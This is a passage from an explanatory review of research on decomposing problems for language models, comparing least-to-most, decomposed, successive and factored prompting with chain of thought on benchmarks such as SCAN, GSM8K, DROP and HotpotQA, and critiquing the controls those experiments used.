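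A later result shows that separate calls aren't always necessary. In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a single prompt that describes the basic skills, such as getting the last letter of a word, and then gives worked examples that name the skill used at each step. On 12-word lists, ChatGPT scored 100% with this prompt and 72.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. Chen and colleagues also compared it with least-to-most and decomposed prompting on several tasks, and both of those methods still lost accuracy quickly as the problems got harder.

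Their letter task may have been a little easier than the one Zhou and colleagues used, because the example answer leaves a space between the letters. The worked example also builds its list of letters one at a time, as least-to-most prompting did and the ordinary chain of thought did not. Together with the 100% score, this suggests that a good part of the original gain came from a better procedure. It doesn't contradict the results of the rolled-out controls, since those used a different model and a harder step. A stronger model may be better at finding the right list in a crowded context.

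### Arithmetic with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on arithmetic that GPT-3 couldn't otherwise do. In the first experiment, the model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) * 7) * 6. The examples showed either the answer alone or every stage of the simplification, starting with (9 + −2 * 7) * 6. An expression's depth is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence.

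In the second experiment, each function was a sum of two copies of the one before, such as g(x) = 2 * f(x + 1) + 5 * f(x − 3). One type of call worked out which function values were needed, and another computed the result from those values. The number of values needed grows exponentially with depth. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Depth | Nested, steps written | Nested, answer only | Nested, answer only with padding | Branched, separate calls | Branched, answer only |
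|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 13.90 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 2.75 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The nested experiment uses a single call, so it compares a chain of thought with no written steps. As a useful control, EleutherAI padded some of the answer-only prompts with spaces to match the length of the written steps, which gave the model the same opportunity for extra computation. The padded prompts did slightly worse than the unpadded ones, much as Wei and colleagues found with rows of dots.

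Errors grew with depth here as well. Among correctly formatted answers, the proportion of incorrect steps rose from 34% at depth 1 to 80% at depth 3. The proportion of badly formed answers, often with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%. EleutherAI suggests that each step had become too complex, which makes sense because the model has to copy the rest of the expression every time it simplifies one part.

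Only the branched experiment used separate calls, and it did not include a chain-of-thought baseline for comparison. Accuracy was also very low, possibly because the published example prompt contains errors. It states that f(5) = 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44. If the prompts used in the experiment had the same fault, the model was learning the recomposition step from examples that contradicted themselves.

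EleutherAI also tried GPT-3 on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems with five options. It scored 22.5% with written steps in the examples, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI thinks the written steps left out the difficult part, such as realising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time. In the nested expressions, by contrast, the brackets determine what to do next.

### Parts that need their context

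SCAN divides neatly because its pieces always mean the same thing. "Walk twice" becomes two walking actions whatever surrounds it. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) moved to CFQ, a benchmark in which the model translates English questions into a database query language. CFQ has a much larger vocabulary and more complicated grammar, and its pieces don't have fixed translations. For example, "a art director" refers in one question to whoever did the art direction for a particular film and in another to a person's job, so the correct query is different.

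Drozdov and colleagues therefore had to change least-to-most prompting. In their version, a series of prompts first has the model identify the sentence's clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. The method uses this analysis to produce a sequence of complete but simpler questions. For "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", where M1 and M2 stand for names, one of these is "What was produced by a art director". The model translates the questions in order, ending with the full question, and each prompt includes all the earlier translations.

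The method averaged 95.0% on three CFQ splits that test new combinations of familiar elements. The best earlier system, which had trained on the full dataset, averaged 90.9%. On 500 questions from one of the splits, the new method scored 94.4% and chain of thought 87.2%. This seven-point lead is much smaller than the one on SCAN, even though CFQ is the harder benchmark, probably because the chain-of-thought baseline was much stronger. Its prompts included examples that resembled the question, and its final answer was a vote over 16 attempts.

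Part of the seven points may come from the choice of examples. Drozdov and colleagues picked least-to-most examples whose grammatical structure matched the parts of the question, but picked chain-of-thought examples that shared words with the question. The decomposition helped find good examples, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helped once the examples were chosen.

The method also scored 99.2% on COGS, another translation benchmark, so decomposition can work on more natural language. The method still goes from simple to complex, but it doesn't solve the parts independently. Drozdov and colleagues say they couldn't have the model translate each piece separately, because a piece may not be a proper sentence and its translation depends on its context.

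### The decomposition was in the prompt

In these experiments, people wrote the decomposition into the prompts, and in the nested arithmetic the brackets fix the order of the steps, so the results can't show that the model would have found a plan itself.

The model wasn't just copying a fixed sequence of steps, because it had to apply the plan to inputs that the examples didn't cover. With a planning prompt whose examples contained two and three words, text-davinci-002 split lists of up to 12 words without a mistake. The letter-position prompts included no examples of finding a third letter. The questions in CFQ's test splits combined elements in ways that the examples did not.

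This is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't address most of the objection, because splitting off the twelfth word is the same operation as splitting off the third. Zhou and colleagues themselves say the results on the letter task and SCAN were exceptional because decomposition there is "relatively straightforward". They add that a prompt that teaches a model to split mathematics problems doesn't teach it to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

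Other experiments give the model less of the plan. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions of the basic skills, and ChatGPT still scored 100% on the 12-word lists. But people wrote the examples of how to combine the skills, and those seem harder to do without. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open-source models examples of simple tasks and tested them on tasks that combined the same skills. The simple examples sometimes made performance worse. The models generally had trouble recognising which skills to use and putting them together, even with chain-of-thought examples. Liu and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that it is important to match each example to the right step of the combined task, and a hand-written decomposition provides that information.

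### Newer models without decomposition

Recent models can carry out far longer procedures in a single call. When Sinha and colleagues had models do many steps of the dictionary task in one turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432, both writing out reasoning before answering. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed over 100. The reasoning models were also no longer affected by mistakes in the earlier record. Finding a letter and joining it is about as hard as looking up a number and adding it, so a 12-word list is unlikely to challenge models like these.

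Many models still lose accuracy on longer procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two numbers and a complete list of arithmetic steps, each using results from earlier steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95 steps. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the largest, Kimi-K2.5, was among the six whose accuracy dropped by more than 55 percentage points. Panda and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

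The constant-error calculation greatly underestimates this average, whereas it overestimated accuracy on the letter task. An accuracy of 63% at five steps would imply about 0.015% at 95 steps, but the models scored 20%. This is probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy procedures with hard ones. If a fifth of the combinations of model and procedure never produced an error, the average would stay at or above 20% however quickly the others failed.

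In many of the failures, models gave no answer, answered too early or carried out fewer steps than the procedure contained, rather than getting a sum wrong. Ordinary code that sends a model one step at a time, like the controller in decomposed prompting, would prevent skipped steps and early stopping, though Panda and colleagues didn't test this. They found that accuracy fell by a further 24 points on average when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. A controller would have to copy the right earlier results into each call, which is easy here because the procedure names them.

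Length can lower accuracy even when a task has only one step. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on sequences of letters or numbers, in which the last item is a query about the earlier ones. On the letter task, all three models scored above 88% with 32 items and above 65% with 100. On the number task, they scored below 50% with 32 items and below 10% with 100. These scores probably depend a lot on how much the models reason before answering, since that made a large difference on the dictionary task. The number of steps is therefore not a consistent measure of difficulty, because the same look-up can become much less reliable as the sequence gets longer.

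Training can replace some of the prompting used in 2022, but accuracy still tends to fall as outputs get longer. On SCAN's length split, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares models trained to imitate correct answers with models trained with rewards for correct results. The reward-trained models did better, but accuracy generally declined for both once the correct output was longer than about 26 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

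*The Imitation Game* (2025) reports better length generalization from training on very explicit chains of thought that imitate the small steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way on short problems did better on long ones than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On most of the difficult tasks, the smaller model's accuracy didn't drop sharply as the problems got longer. It used a single chain of thought, but people still chose the steps and put the decomposition into the training data instead of the prompt.

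## Accuracy on reading and mathematics benchmarks

For the artificial tasks, researchers wrote a known procedure into the prompts or the training data. Each word problem or reading question needs its own plan, which the model has to find with only a few examples from other questions as a guide. Decomposition still beats chain of thought on many of these benchmarks, but its leads range from nothing to about 15 points, compared with 42 points on 12-word letter lists and 83 on SCAN. Some of the leads on these benchmarks also come partly from other changes introduced with decomposition, such as a calculator, a search engine or better examples.

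### Short and long word problems

Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on GSM8K with a single worked example, about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The model solved 62.39% of the problems when the example was in least-to-most form and 60.87% when it was written as a chain of thought. They also broke the scores down by the number of steps in the expected solution. They published only percentages, but the counts below reproduce those percentages and add up to the benchmark's 1,319 test problems.

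| Steps needed | Problems | Least-to-most | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 243 (74.53%) | 250 (76.68%) | −7 |
| 3 | 370 | 255 (68.91%) | 249 (67.29%) | +6 |
| 4 | 298 | 178 (59.73%) | 177 (59.39%) | +1 |
| 5 or more | 325 | 147 (45.23%) | 127 (39.07%) | +20 |
| All | 1,319 | 823 (62.39%) | 803 (60.87%) | +20 |

On problems with up to four steps, the two methods solved the same number, 676 each. The whole lead comes from the longest problems, and even there it is uncertain. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more about one time in nine. That estimate is probably too high, because both methods attempted the same problems and must have solved many of the same ones, which makes a large gap less likely to arise by chance. But this is also the largest of four gaps, and the largest of several gaps is the most likely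 to be partly due to chance.

If the lead is real, a plausible cause is that the worked example has only two steps, so a model that imitates it closely may stop too early on a problem that needs five. Listing the subquestions makes the model determine the number of steps before it does any arithmetic. On two-step problems, the example already has the right length, so listing the subquestions adds little, and least-to-most prompting did slightly worse.

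The first call writes both the list and the solutions, so none of this involves separate solvers. The second call, which only asks for the final number, may help a little. A similar call added 14.6 points for Khot and colleagues on a sample of 300 GSM8K questions. Zhou and colleagues describe no such call for their chain-of-thought prompt. On some of the 20 problems, the chain of thought may therefore have been right without the model stating the answer in the expected form.

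### Better examples closed the gap

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the apple problem with examples from GSM8K's training problems. With these prompts, chain of thought solved 68.61% and least-to-most prompting 68.01%, so chain of thought was now ahead by eight problems. Least-to-most prompting gained nothing over a single chain of thought even though it used separate planning and solving calls this time and had examples of plans in addition to the solved problems that both methods shared. Zhou and colleagues note that most of the test problems need no more steps than the new examples contain. The plan therefore seems to have helped only when the examples had fewer steps than the test problems needed.

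The choice of examples mattered much more than the method. Compared with the apple problem, the new examples added 7.7 points to chain of thought and 5.6 to least-to-most prompting. The number of examples can't be the main reason for these gains, because the eight-example prompt from the original chain-of-thought paper scored only 61.18%, barely above the prompt with just the apple problem.

A footnote shows how a small error in a prompt can distort such a comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, one of the four chain-of-thought examples lacked its last step. The problem asks how much change Sandy gets from $20 after buying drinks, but the example stopped at the $17 cost of the drinks and didn't calculate the $3 of change. Chain of thought scored 62.77% with that prompt, and correcting the example raised the score by 5.8 points. With the faulty prompt as the baseline, decomposition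 would have appeared to have a 5.2-point advantage.

The least-to-most prompts are also flawed. Their plan for Sandy's order includes subquestions about the cost of the cappuccinos, iced teas and espressos, but not the two lattes. A complete plan might raise the least-to-most score too. A single bad example in a hand-written prompt can shift a score by a few points, which is about the size of most gaps between prompts on the mathematics and reading benchmarks.

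### Questions about paragraphs

Least-to-most prompting has much clearer leads on DROP. Zhou and colleagues used only the questions with numerical answers and divided them into those about American football games and the rest. They tested two GPT-3 models and a third model with 540 billion parameters. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Questions | Answer only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Lead over chain of thought |
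|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Non-football | 58.78 | 74.77 | 82.45 | 7.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | Football | 62.73 | 59.56 | 73.42 | 13.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Non-football | 49.40 | 60.80 | 74.20 | 13.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Football | 54.40 | 57.40 | 63.40 | 6.0 |
| 540-billion-parameter model | Non-football | 56.54 | 63.84 | 79.24 | 15.4 |
| 540-billion-parameter model | Football | 60.47 | 67.35 | 69.98 | 2.6 |

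Zhou and colleagues think the leads are large because most DROP problems "can be trivially decomposed". Their examples support this. The two subquestions for "How many Pakistanis and Indonesians are in Bahrain?" come almost directly from its wording. But in a GSM8K problem the model often has to work out which quantity to find first, and they report that hand-written decompositions fixed nearly all of their failures there.

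Ease of splitting can't fully explain the leads, though. The lead is larger on football questions for code-davinci-002 but smaller on them for the other two models, even though the questions come from the same benchmark and divide the same way for every model. The chain-of-thought baseline for code-davinci-002 was also unusually poor on football questions. It did worse than answering with no reasoning, which accounts for part of the 13.9-point lead. Against the answer-only prompt, the lead is 10.7 points.

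One possible reason is a difference between the prompts. Both contain a worked example about how many points the Baltimore Ravens had at half-time. In the chain-of-thought version, the game report includes the 10–7 half-time lead, and the solution copies the 10. In the least-to-most version, the report omits the score, and the solution adds seven points for a touchdown and three for a field goal. Only the second example shows the model how to work out a score from its parts, which football questions often require, though a chain of thought could include the same addition. The least-to-most prompts also had more examples overall, with five or six plans and three solved passages versus three chains of thought.

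Zhou and colleagues also give examples in which least-to-most prompting succeeded and chain of thought failed. They chose these examples to show the strengths of least-to-most prompting, so the examples illustrate how it can help but are not evidence of how often it does. One passage is about Henry Killigrew, who married Catherine in 1566 and, after her death in 1583, remarried in 1590. The question is how many years Catherine lived after marrying Killigrew. With chain of thought, the model used the date of the second wedding, subtracted 1583 from 1590 and answered seven. With least-to-most prompting, it first answered "When did Catherine marry Killigrew?", found 1566, and correctly answered 17. Writing down which fact it needed seems to have led the model to the right sentence.

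Another passage gives Buick's production as 37 cars in 1904 and 750 in 1905, and the question is how many it built in that period. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model subtracted instead of adding. It may have copied the operation from the prompt's three examples, which all end in a subtraction. But the three solved passages in the least-to-most prompt also end in subtractions, and with that prompt the model added correctly. The difference in examples is therefore a weaker explanation here, and having the two figures as separate answers seems to have made it easier for the model to choose the right operation.

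### Calculators and matched examples

Dua and colleagues tested successive prompting on DROP with GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion parameters. Since the answering calls never contain the original question, a gain would be better evidence for self-contained subquestions than one from least-to-most prompting. The worked examples came from the 300 hand-decomposed DROP questions, from the artificial questions based on Wikipedia tables, or from both. The F1 scores were:

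| Method | Artificial examples | DROP examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22.7 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| Chain of thought | 25.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Successive prompting, no calculator | 27.2 | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| Successive prompting with calculator | 28.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The lead over chain of thought is 3.5 to 4.6 points with the calculator and 1.9 to 3.1 points without it. So the calculator accounts for a third to a half of the lead, whichever examples the prompts contain.

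The new examples that successive prompting looks up at every step may partly explain the rest of the lead. For a simple question, it can retrieve solved simple questions that came from quite different complex ones. Dua and colleagues regard this as the main strength of their method, and illustrate it with the question of how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. The chain of thought listed five field goals from the entire game and then miscounted them as seven. Successive prompting began with a simple question about which field goals were kicked in the first half, which returned three, and then counted them correctly.

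The look-up can also retrieve unsuitable examples, because it compares questions by their wording and ignores the passage. For "How many people were not Germans, in terms of percentage?", the word "not" brings up examples that involve negation, even where the passage calls for a different operation. Dua and colleagues didn't test successive prompting with a fixed set of examples, so it is unknown how much of the last two or three points comes from the examples and how much from the splitting.

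A further experiment suggests that poor answers to the subquestions held the method back more than the subquestions themselves did. Dua and colleagues replaced the two halves of the system, separately and together, with models trained for the job. A trained model for writing the simple questions raised F1 from 30.8 to 31.4. A trained model for answering them raised it to 40.3, and training both halves raised it to 51.3. Better subquestions thus added 11 points once the answers had improved, but only 0.6 points before that. GPT-J was especially weak at simple questions whose answer is a list, such as all the field goals in a half, and the later counting and sorting steps depend on those lists.

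Splitting the task let the researchers find the weak part and replace it, which isn't possible with a single chain of thought. This helps the people who build the system, but it doesn't show that the same model, with the same examples, reasons better when it works in pieces.

### One search or several

In the DROP experiments, the model always has the relevant paragraph, but for open-domain questions it has to find the text first. This is a strong reason to split the question, because the model can't search for a name it doesn't know yet. A search using the full question about the Lost Gravity roller coaster is unlikely to find the page about its manufacturer, Mack Rides, but if a first search finds the manufacturer's name, a second can use it.

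Khot and colleagues tested decomposed prompting on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The baseline searched once with the full question and added the paragraphs it found to the prompt, while decomposed prompting searched once for each subquestion. To keep the baseline competitive, they tried several numbers of paragraphs on 100 questions set aside from the test and used the number that worked best. The baseline's search could return up to ten paragraphs with the larger model, and each subquestion's search could return up to six.

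On 300 questions from each dataset, separate searches gave better answers than one search in five of six comparisons. The exception was Codex (code-davinci-002) on HotpotQA, where both methods did about equally well. The smaller Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, did benefit on HotpotQA, and Khot and colleagues note that the gains on that dataset came mostly from the smaller models. However, a GPT-3-sized model still wrote the subquestions for them. Khot and colleagues found that smaller models couldn't reliably produce the required format.

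The gains show that the searches have to happen in sequence because of where the information is. They are weaker evidence about the reasoning, which happens in one call at the end, with the full question and all the paragraphs provided. A natural control would be a single chain of thought that can pause to search whenever it needs a fact, since it would get the same documents without handing any subquestion to a separate solver. Khot and colleagues compared their method with a single search and with no search, and neither can look up Mack Rides by name.

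### Questions that need only one fact

HotpotQA probably behaved differently partly because many of its questions need less reasoning than they appear to. The questions were meant to require several hops, each a fact that the solver must look up. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a single-hop model that reached 67 F1 on the dataset, about as good as the best multi-hop models of the time. They also withheld some of the paragraphs that people were supposed to need, and people still answered over 80% of the questions.

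Min and colleagues explain that a question with several parts may have a shortcut if it asks for a specific type of thing or depends on redundant facts. Suppose a question asks which country the builder of the ride Lost Gravity is from, and the paragraphs about the ride mention only one country. A reader can answer "Germany" without finding out who built it. A strong model may take such a shortcut and answer correctly in one call, in which case a decomposed method can't do better.

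This might explain the tie for Codex, but nobody checked which of the 300 questions had shortcuts. Min and colleagues also studied a different kind of model, in a setting where the model is given the paragraphs to read. But their result undermines an assumption behind all of these comparisons, that a benchmark of multi-part questions measures multi-part reasoning. A method that splits every question and a chain of thought can both reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to their intermediate steps.

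Some DROP questions can also be answered without a correct decomposition. Dua and colleagues checked 50 questions that successive prompting had answered correctly using only worked examples, and found that 12% had a wrong decomposition, usually because the model had repeated the original question. For instance, if a game report mentions only one field goal, the model can say who kicked the longest without listing or comparing field goals.

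When a model can use a shortcut to answer a question directly, decomposing the question can lower accuracy, because the model now has to get several steps right. Dua and colleagues say that a model should answer a question like "What was Barth's second field goal?" directly if it can. The right size for a subquestion therefore depends on the model and grows as models improve. Dua and colleagues expected that the kinds of question they had generated might not need any decomposition for newer models.

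### What training does to the advantage

Most of these experiments gave the model only a few examples. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, varied the amount of training data across a range of models and datasets that provide the text to be read. With few examples, decompositions improved exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, by several points. With a few hundred examples or more, they no longer helped and sometimes made performance worse.

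The experiments of Dua and colleagues fall near that boundary. They trained three other question-answering models on their 300 DROP examples, with and without the hand-written decompositions, and with and without extra artificial data. The decompositions raised F1 in all six comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 2.9 points. For one of the three models, the artificial data alone added 18 points. These results are consistent with the claim by Wei, Lawrie and colleagues that decompositions can add little more at this stage, but not with their claim that decompositions do harm.

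Wei, Lawrie and colleagues infer that models learn to decompose questions implicitly, even from limited data. If so, the questions do split, and the trained model splits them without writing down the steps. But a few hundred examples may instead be enough for the model to learn a benchmark's shortcuts and answer without splitting the questions at all. Explicit decompositions would be redundant in either case, and we can't tell from accuracy which explanation is right. That would require testing the trained models on questions without shortcuts.

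The same ambiguity affects what we should expect from models that companies have since trained to reason at length before answering. The models in the GSM8K, DROP and open-domain comparisons had no such training. If least-to-most prompting helped on GSM8K mainly by getting the model to write solutions longer than its example, reasoning training should remove most of that benefit, because models with this training already write long solutions without examples, as R1 did on the dictionary task. The benefit of separate searches should last longer, because a model can't include an unfamiliar manufacturer's name in its first search, however long it reasons.

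### A control with pictures

Research on questions about images more directly tests where a decomposed system's advantage comes from. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a short program to answer a question about an image. For "How many black cats are in the image?", the program finds all the cats, keeps the black ones and counts them, calling a separate vision model for each kind of step. One of these models, BLIP-2, can also answer the whole question alone, so it is a natural monolithic baseline.

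The original version of ViperGPT scored an average of 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2 on two benchmarks, but its developers had chosen a different set of tools for each one. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) gave the system the same full set of tools for every benchmark, and it scored an average of 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2. On GQA, a benchmark of compositional questions, its lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, a lead of 11.1 points became a deficit of 3.6. The language model split the questions into steps in both versions, so the splitting alone can't have produced the original advantage.

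ViperGPT's developers hadn't released their benchmark-specific prompts, so Khandelwal and colleagues had to compare the published scores with scores from their own reconstruction. Some of the drop could come from other differences between the two versions. Their experiments on individual tools avoid this problem because both sides of each comparison use the reconstruction. With BLIP-2 as its only tool, the system kept 95% of its performance on questions with free-form answers and did better than the full system on multiple-choice questions. Most of the specialised tools therefore contributed little on these benchmarks, although without BLIP-2 the others could still make up much of the loss.

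ViperGPT had one large lead, scoring 52.9% to BLIP-2's 26.2% on the multiple-choice version of the A-OKVQA benchmark. Each question had four options, so BLIP-2 did barely better than guessing, even though it slightly outscored ViperGPT on the free-form version. A likely cause is how each system picked an option. BLIP-2 had to choose the option it rated most probable as text, while ViperGPT answered freely and a separate language model matched its answer to the nearest option. This matching step resembles the answer extraction on GSM8K.

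Khandelwal and colleagues also adapted successive prompting to pictures, with BLIP-2 answering the simple questions. On free-form questions, the adapted method reached 92% of the performance of a version of ViperGPT that used only BLIP-2. On two multiple-choice benchmarks it beat that version, by 4% on A-OKVQA and 17% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Since both systems split the question, the difference must come from something else, such as reasoning in ordinary language instead of code. Science questions often need background knowledge that a language model has and a short program can't easily express.

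### Prompt engineering or factored cognition

A sceptic can accept all of these gains and still doubt that they have much to do with factored cognition. Factored cognition requires a separate process to solve part of the problem, while prompt engineering is anything that gets a model to reason more productively, including better examples, a written plan or a reminder to state the answer. The sceptic considers the two quite different and thinks that, outside contrived tasks, factored cognition hardly ever beats good prompt engineering.

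The GSM8K results fit this view closely. The one-example version of least-to-most prompting has a small lead, but it does all its reasoning in one call, so it is prompt engineering. The version with separate calls has no lead. An extra call counts as factored cognition only if it takes over some of the reasoning. Khot and colleagues' gain from answer extraction did come from a separate call, but that call solved no part of the mathematics.

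On DROP, calls take over some of the reasoning. Successive prompting gives the strongest evidence for factored cognition here, because it isolates its answering calls and kept a lead of two or three points even without the calculator. Least-to-most prompting has larger leads, but its final call sees everything, and the chain-of-thought prompts it was compared with had fewer examples and, in one case, less useful ones. A sceptic can fairly ask for a comparison with equally good chain-of-thought examples, but until somebody runs one, the results don't support the sceptic either, since a better prompt might close only part of the gap.

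The open-domain gains are harder to interpret. Separate processes find and read documents that a single search misses, so the work is divided and the improvement isn't due to wording. But a single chain of thought with access to the same search engine might do just as well. If it did, the gains would show that models need to search more than once, which doesn't require separate calls with no access to each other's work.

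The best evidence against the sceptic still comes from the letter-position task, where a single chain of thought followed the same procedure as decomposed prompting and did worse. The sceptic would call that task contrived, and the experiments on GSM8K, DROP and the open-domain questions included no such single-chain control.

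## Experiments that answer each subquestion in a separate context

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested ordinary questions with two methods: factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context, and chain-of-thought (CoT) decomposition, which answers them all in a single call. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether such questions split into self-contained subquestions.

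### The accuracy cost of isolation

The experiments used a single model, built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs people prefer. The model generated five samples, and a second model that predicts human preferences scored them to select the best.

The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks. Two suit step-by-step reasoning: HotpotQA, limited to its yes/no questions, and StrategyQA, where the solver has to work out which facts are relevant. The others are OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The three reasoning methods and a "few-shot" baseline used the same 14 example questions, but the baseline's examples gave answers without reasoning.

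The table gives the percentages of correct answers. The last two columns convert them into numbers of questions.

| Benchmark | Few-shot | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored | Extra correct answers over few-shot, CoT | Extra correct answers over few-shot, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 31 | 18 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 24 | 12 |
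| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 9 | −7 |
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 76 | 25 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions made almost no difference. CoT decomposition had only five fewer correct answers than CoT out of 1,200. Answering the subquestions in separate calls lost another 46, or 3.8 percentage points. A rough check on whether that could be chance is to divide the gap by its standard error:

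```
standard error = √[(0.856 × 0.144 + 0.818 × 0.182) / 1200] ≈ 0.015
0.038 / 0.015 ≈ 2.5
```

A gap of 2.5 standard errors would arise by chance about one time in 90. The real uncertainty is probably smaller than the formula gives, because the two methods answered the same questions and the formula assumes they answered different ones.

The model got 79.7% of these questions right without any written reasoning, so the drop from 85.6% to 81.8% is large relative to the benefit of reasoning. Chain of thought added 76 correct answers to the few-shot score, while factored decomposition added 25, about a third as many. Those 25 answers are a lead of 2.1 points, which is only 1.3 standard errors, so isolating the subquestions may have removed nearly all of the benefit.

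The share that survived varies across benchmarks, as you'd expect if some questions split better than others. It was 58% on HotpotQA and 50% on StrategyQA, but only two of 12 extra answers on TruthfulQA, and on OpenBookQA the factored method did worse than no reasoning at all. With 300 questions per benchmark, these differences could easily be noise. The yes/no filter probably also made HotpotQA easier to split. Several of the paper's examples ask whether two bands or musicians have something in common, which divides into two parallel look-ups, like the question about The Shins and Paramore. The filter removed questions that ask for a name or a place, such as where Lost Gravity was manufactured, and those often need chained subquestions.

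In a post about the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers say they have "very low confidence" that this downside generalizes strongly.

### How isolated subquestions failed

The prompt for writing subquestions explains at length that someone else will answer each one without seeing the original question, so the model should never mention "the teacher" without saying who that is. The model still broke this rule at times. For the question of whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites, its first subquestion was which pests affect eggplants, and its second was "Do spiders eat those kinds of pests or parasites?" The call that answered the second subquestion received only that sentence, which doesn't identify "those kinds." It still answered yes, and the final answer was also yes.

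That guess did no harm. Other subquestions that lacked context got no answer at all, sometimes even after the model had asked them again.

Making a subquestion self-contained can also change its meaning. One TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and one of the options is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. In the factored run, the first three subquestions all began with "According to common folklore and mythology", probably to make them self-contained. The subanswers were that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night and that the phase of the moon affects them. The first is wrong if you take the subquestion literally, since vampires do exist in folklore. A fourth subquestion combined all three subanswers and asked when to watch out for vampires. The answer was "During a new moon", which wasn't one of the options, and the final call chose "in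 dark places", which no subanswer had mentioned. CoT decomposition also got this question wrong, so isolation may not have caused the mistake, but its answer, "at night", followed from its last subanswer.

On many questions, the model copied the worked examples and used elimination, with a subquestion for each answer choice. For a question about how to describe a shoe changing form at a certain heat level, each subquestion repeats that whole condition and asks whether the answer could be one of the options, such as the shoe's liquid content, melting range or visual design. These subquestions are self-contained only because each contains nearly all of the original question, so the model has separated the options without dividing the reasoning about any of them.

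Elimination may also explain the poor result on OpenBookQA. The solver has to pick the best option in a multiple-choice question, which often means comparing two that both sound acceptable. A call given only one option can't compare it with the rest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the subanswers occasionally supported several options, and the final call then had to choose between them with no record of which was better. They don't say how often this happened on each benchmark, so the explanation is a guess.

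### Other differences between the prompts

Missing context may not account for all of the 3.8 points, because the factored method's prompts differ from the others in several ways. The answering prompt allows the model to reply "Unknown" if it lacks the context and can't make a reasonable guess, and includes a worked example of this. In a chain of thought, the model has to continue to an answer, and it will sometimes guess right.

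The final prompt tells the model that the subanswers have been selected for their accuracy and that it should "defer to them on all matters", whereas CoT and CoT decomposition end with a neutral request for the most likely answer given the reasoning. If an isolated call gives a wrong subanswer, this instruction discourages the model from correcting it in the final call, even when it otherwise could. This could lower accuracy even if every subquestion had the context it needed.

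Some of the worked examples also have flaws. In the one about adding the largest prime and the largest odd number below 10, the second subquestion asks for the largest number in its own answer instead of referring to the answer to the first. Another example asks whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and its only subquestion repeats that question, whereas the equivalent example for CoT decomposition asks where he was born. The factored prompt therefore shows the model that it may pass on a whole question unsplit. This would help accuracy on easy questions, but questions passed on this way don't test decomposition.

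The choice of examples favours the factored method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues picked the 14 questions for that method's prompt, adding some to fix failures they had noticed, including subquestions that needed more context. They then reused the same questions for the other methods. Selecting the best of five samples might favour chain of thought instead, because a complete chain of thought shows the scorer whether the argument reaches one of the options, which a single subanswer doesn't show.

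It is hard to say whether these differences make the loss from isolation look larger or smaller than it is. A simple control would show the original question to the answering calls and keep everything else the same. If accuracy rose to about 85.6%, missing context would be the likely cause of the loss. If it stayed near 81.8%, the prompts would be a more likely cause.

### Whether the final answer depends on the subanswers

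The final call also includes the original question, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the model used the subanswers. The same paper has tests that bear on this, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran them to measure faithfulness, the extent to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. They hope people can check a model by reading its reasoning, which only works if the model uses that reasoning.

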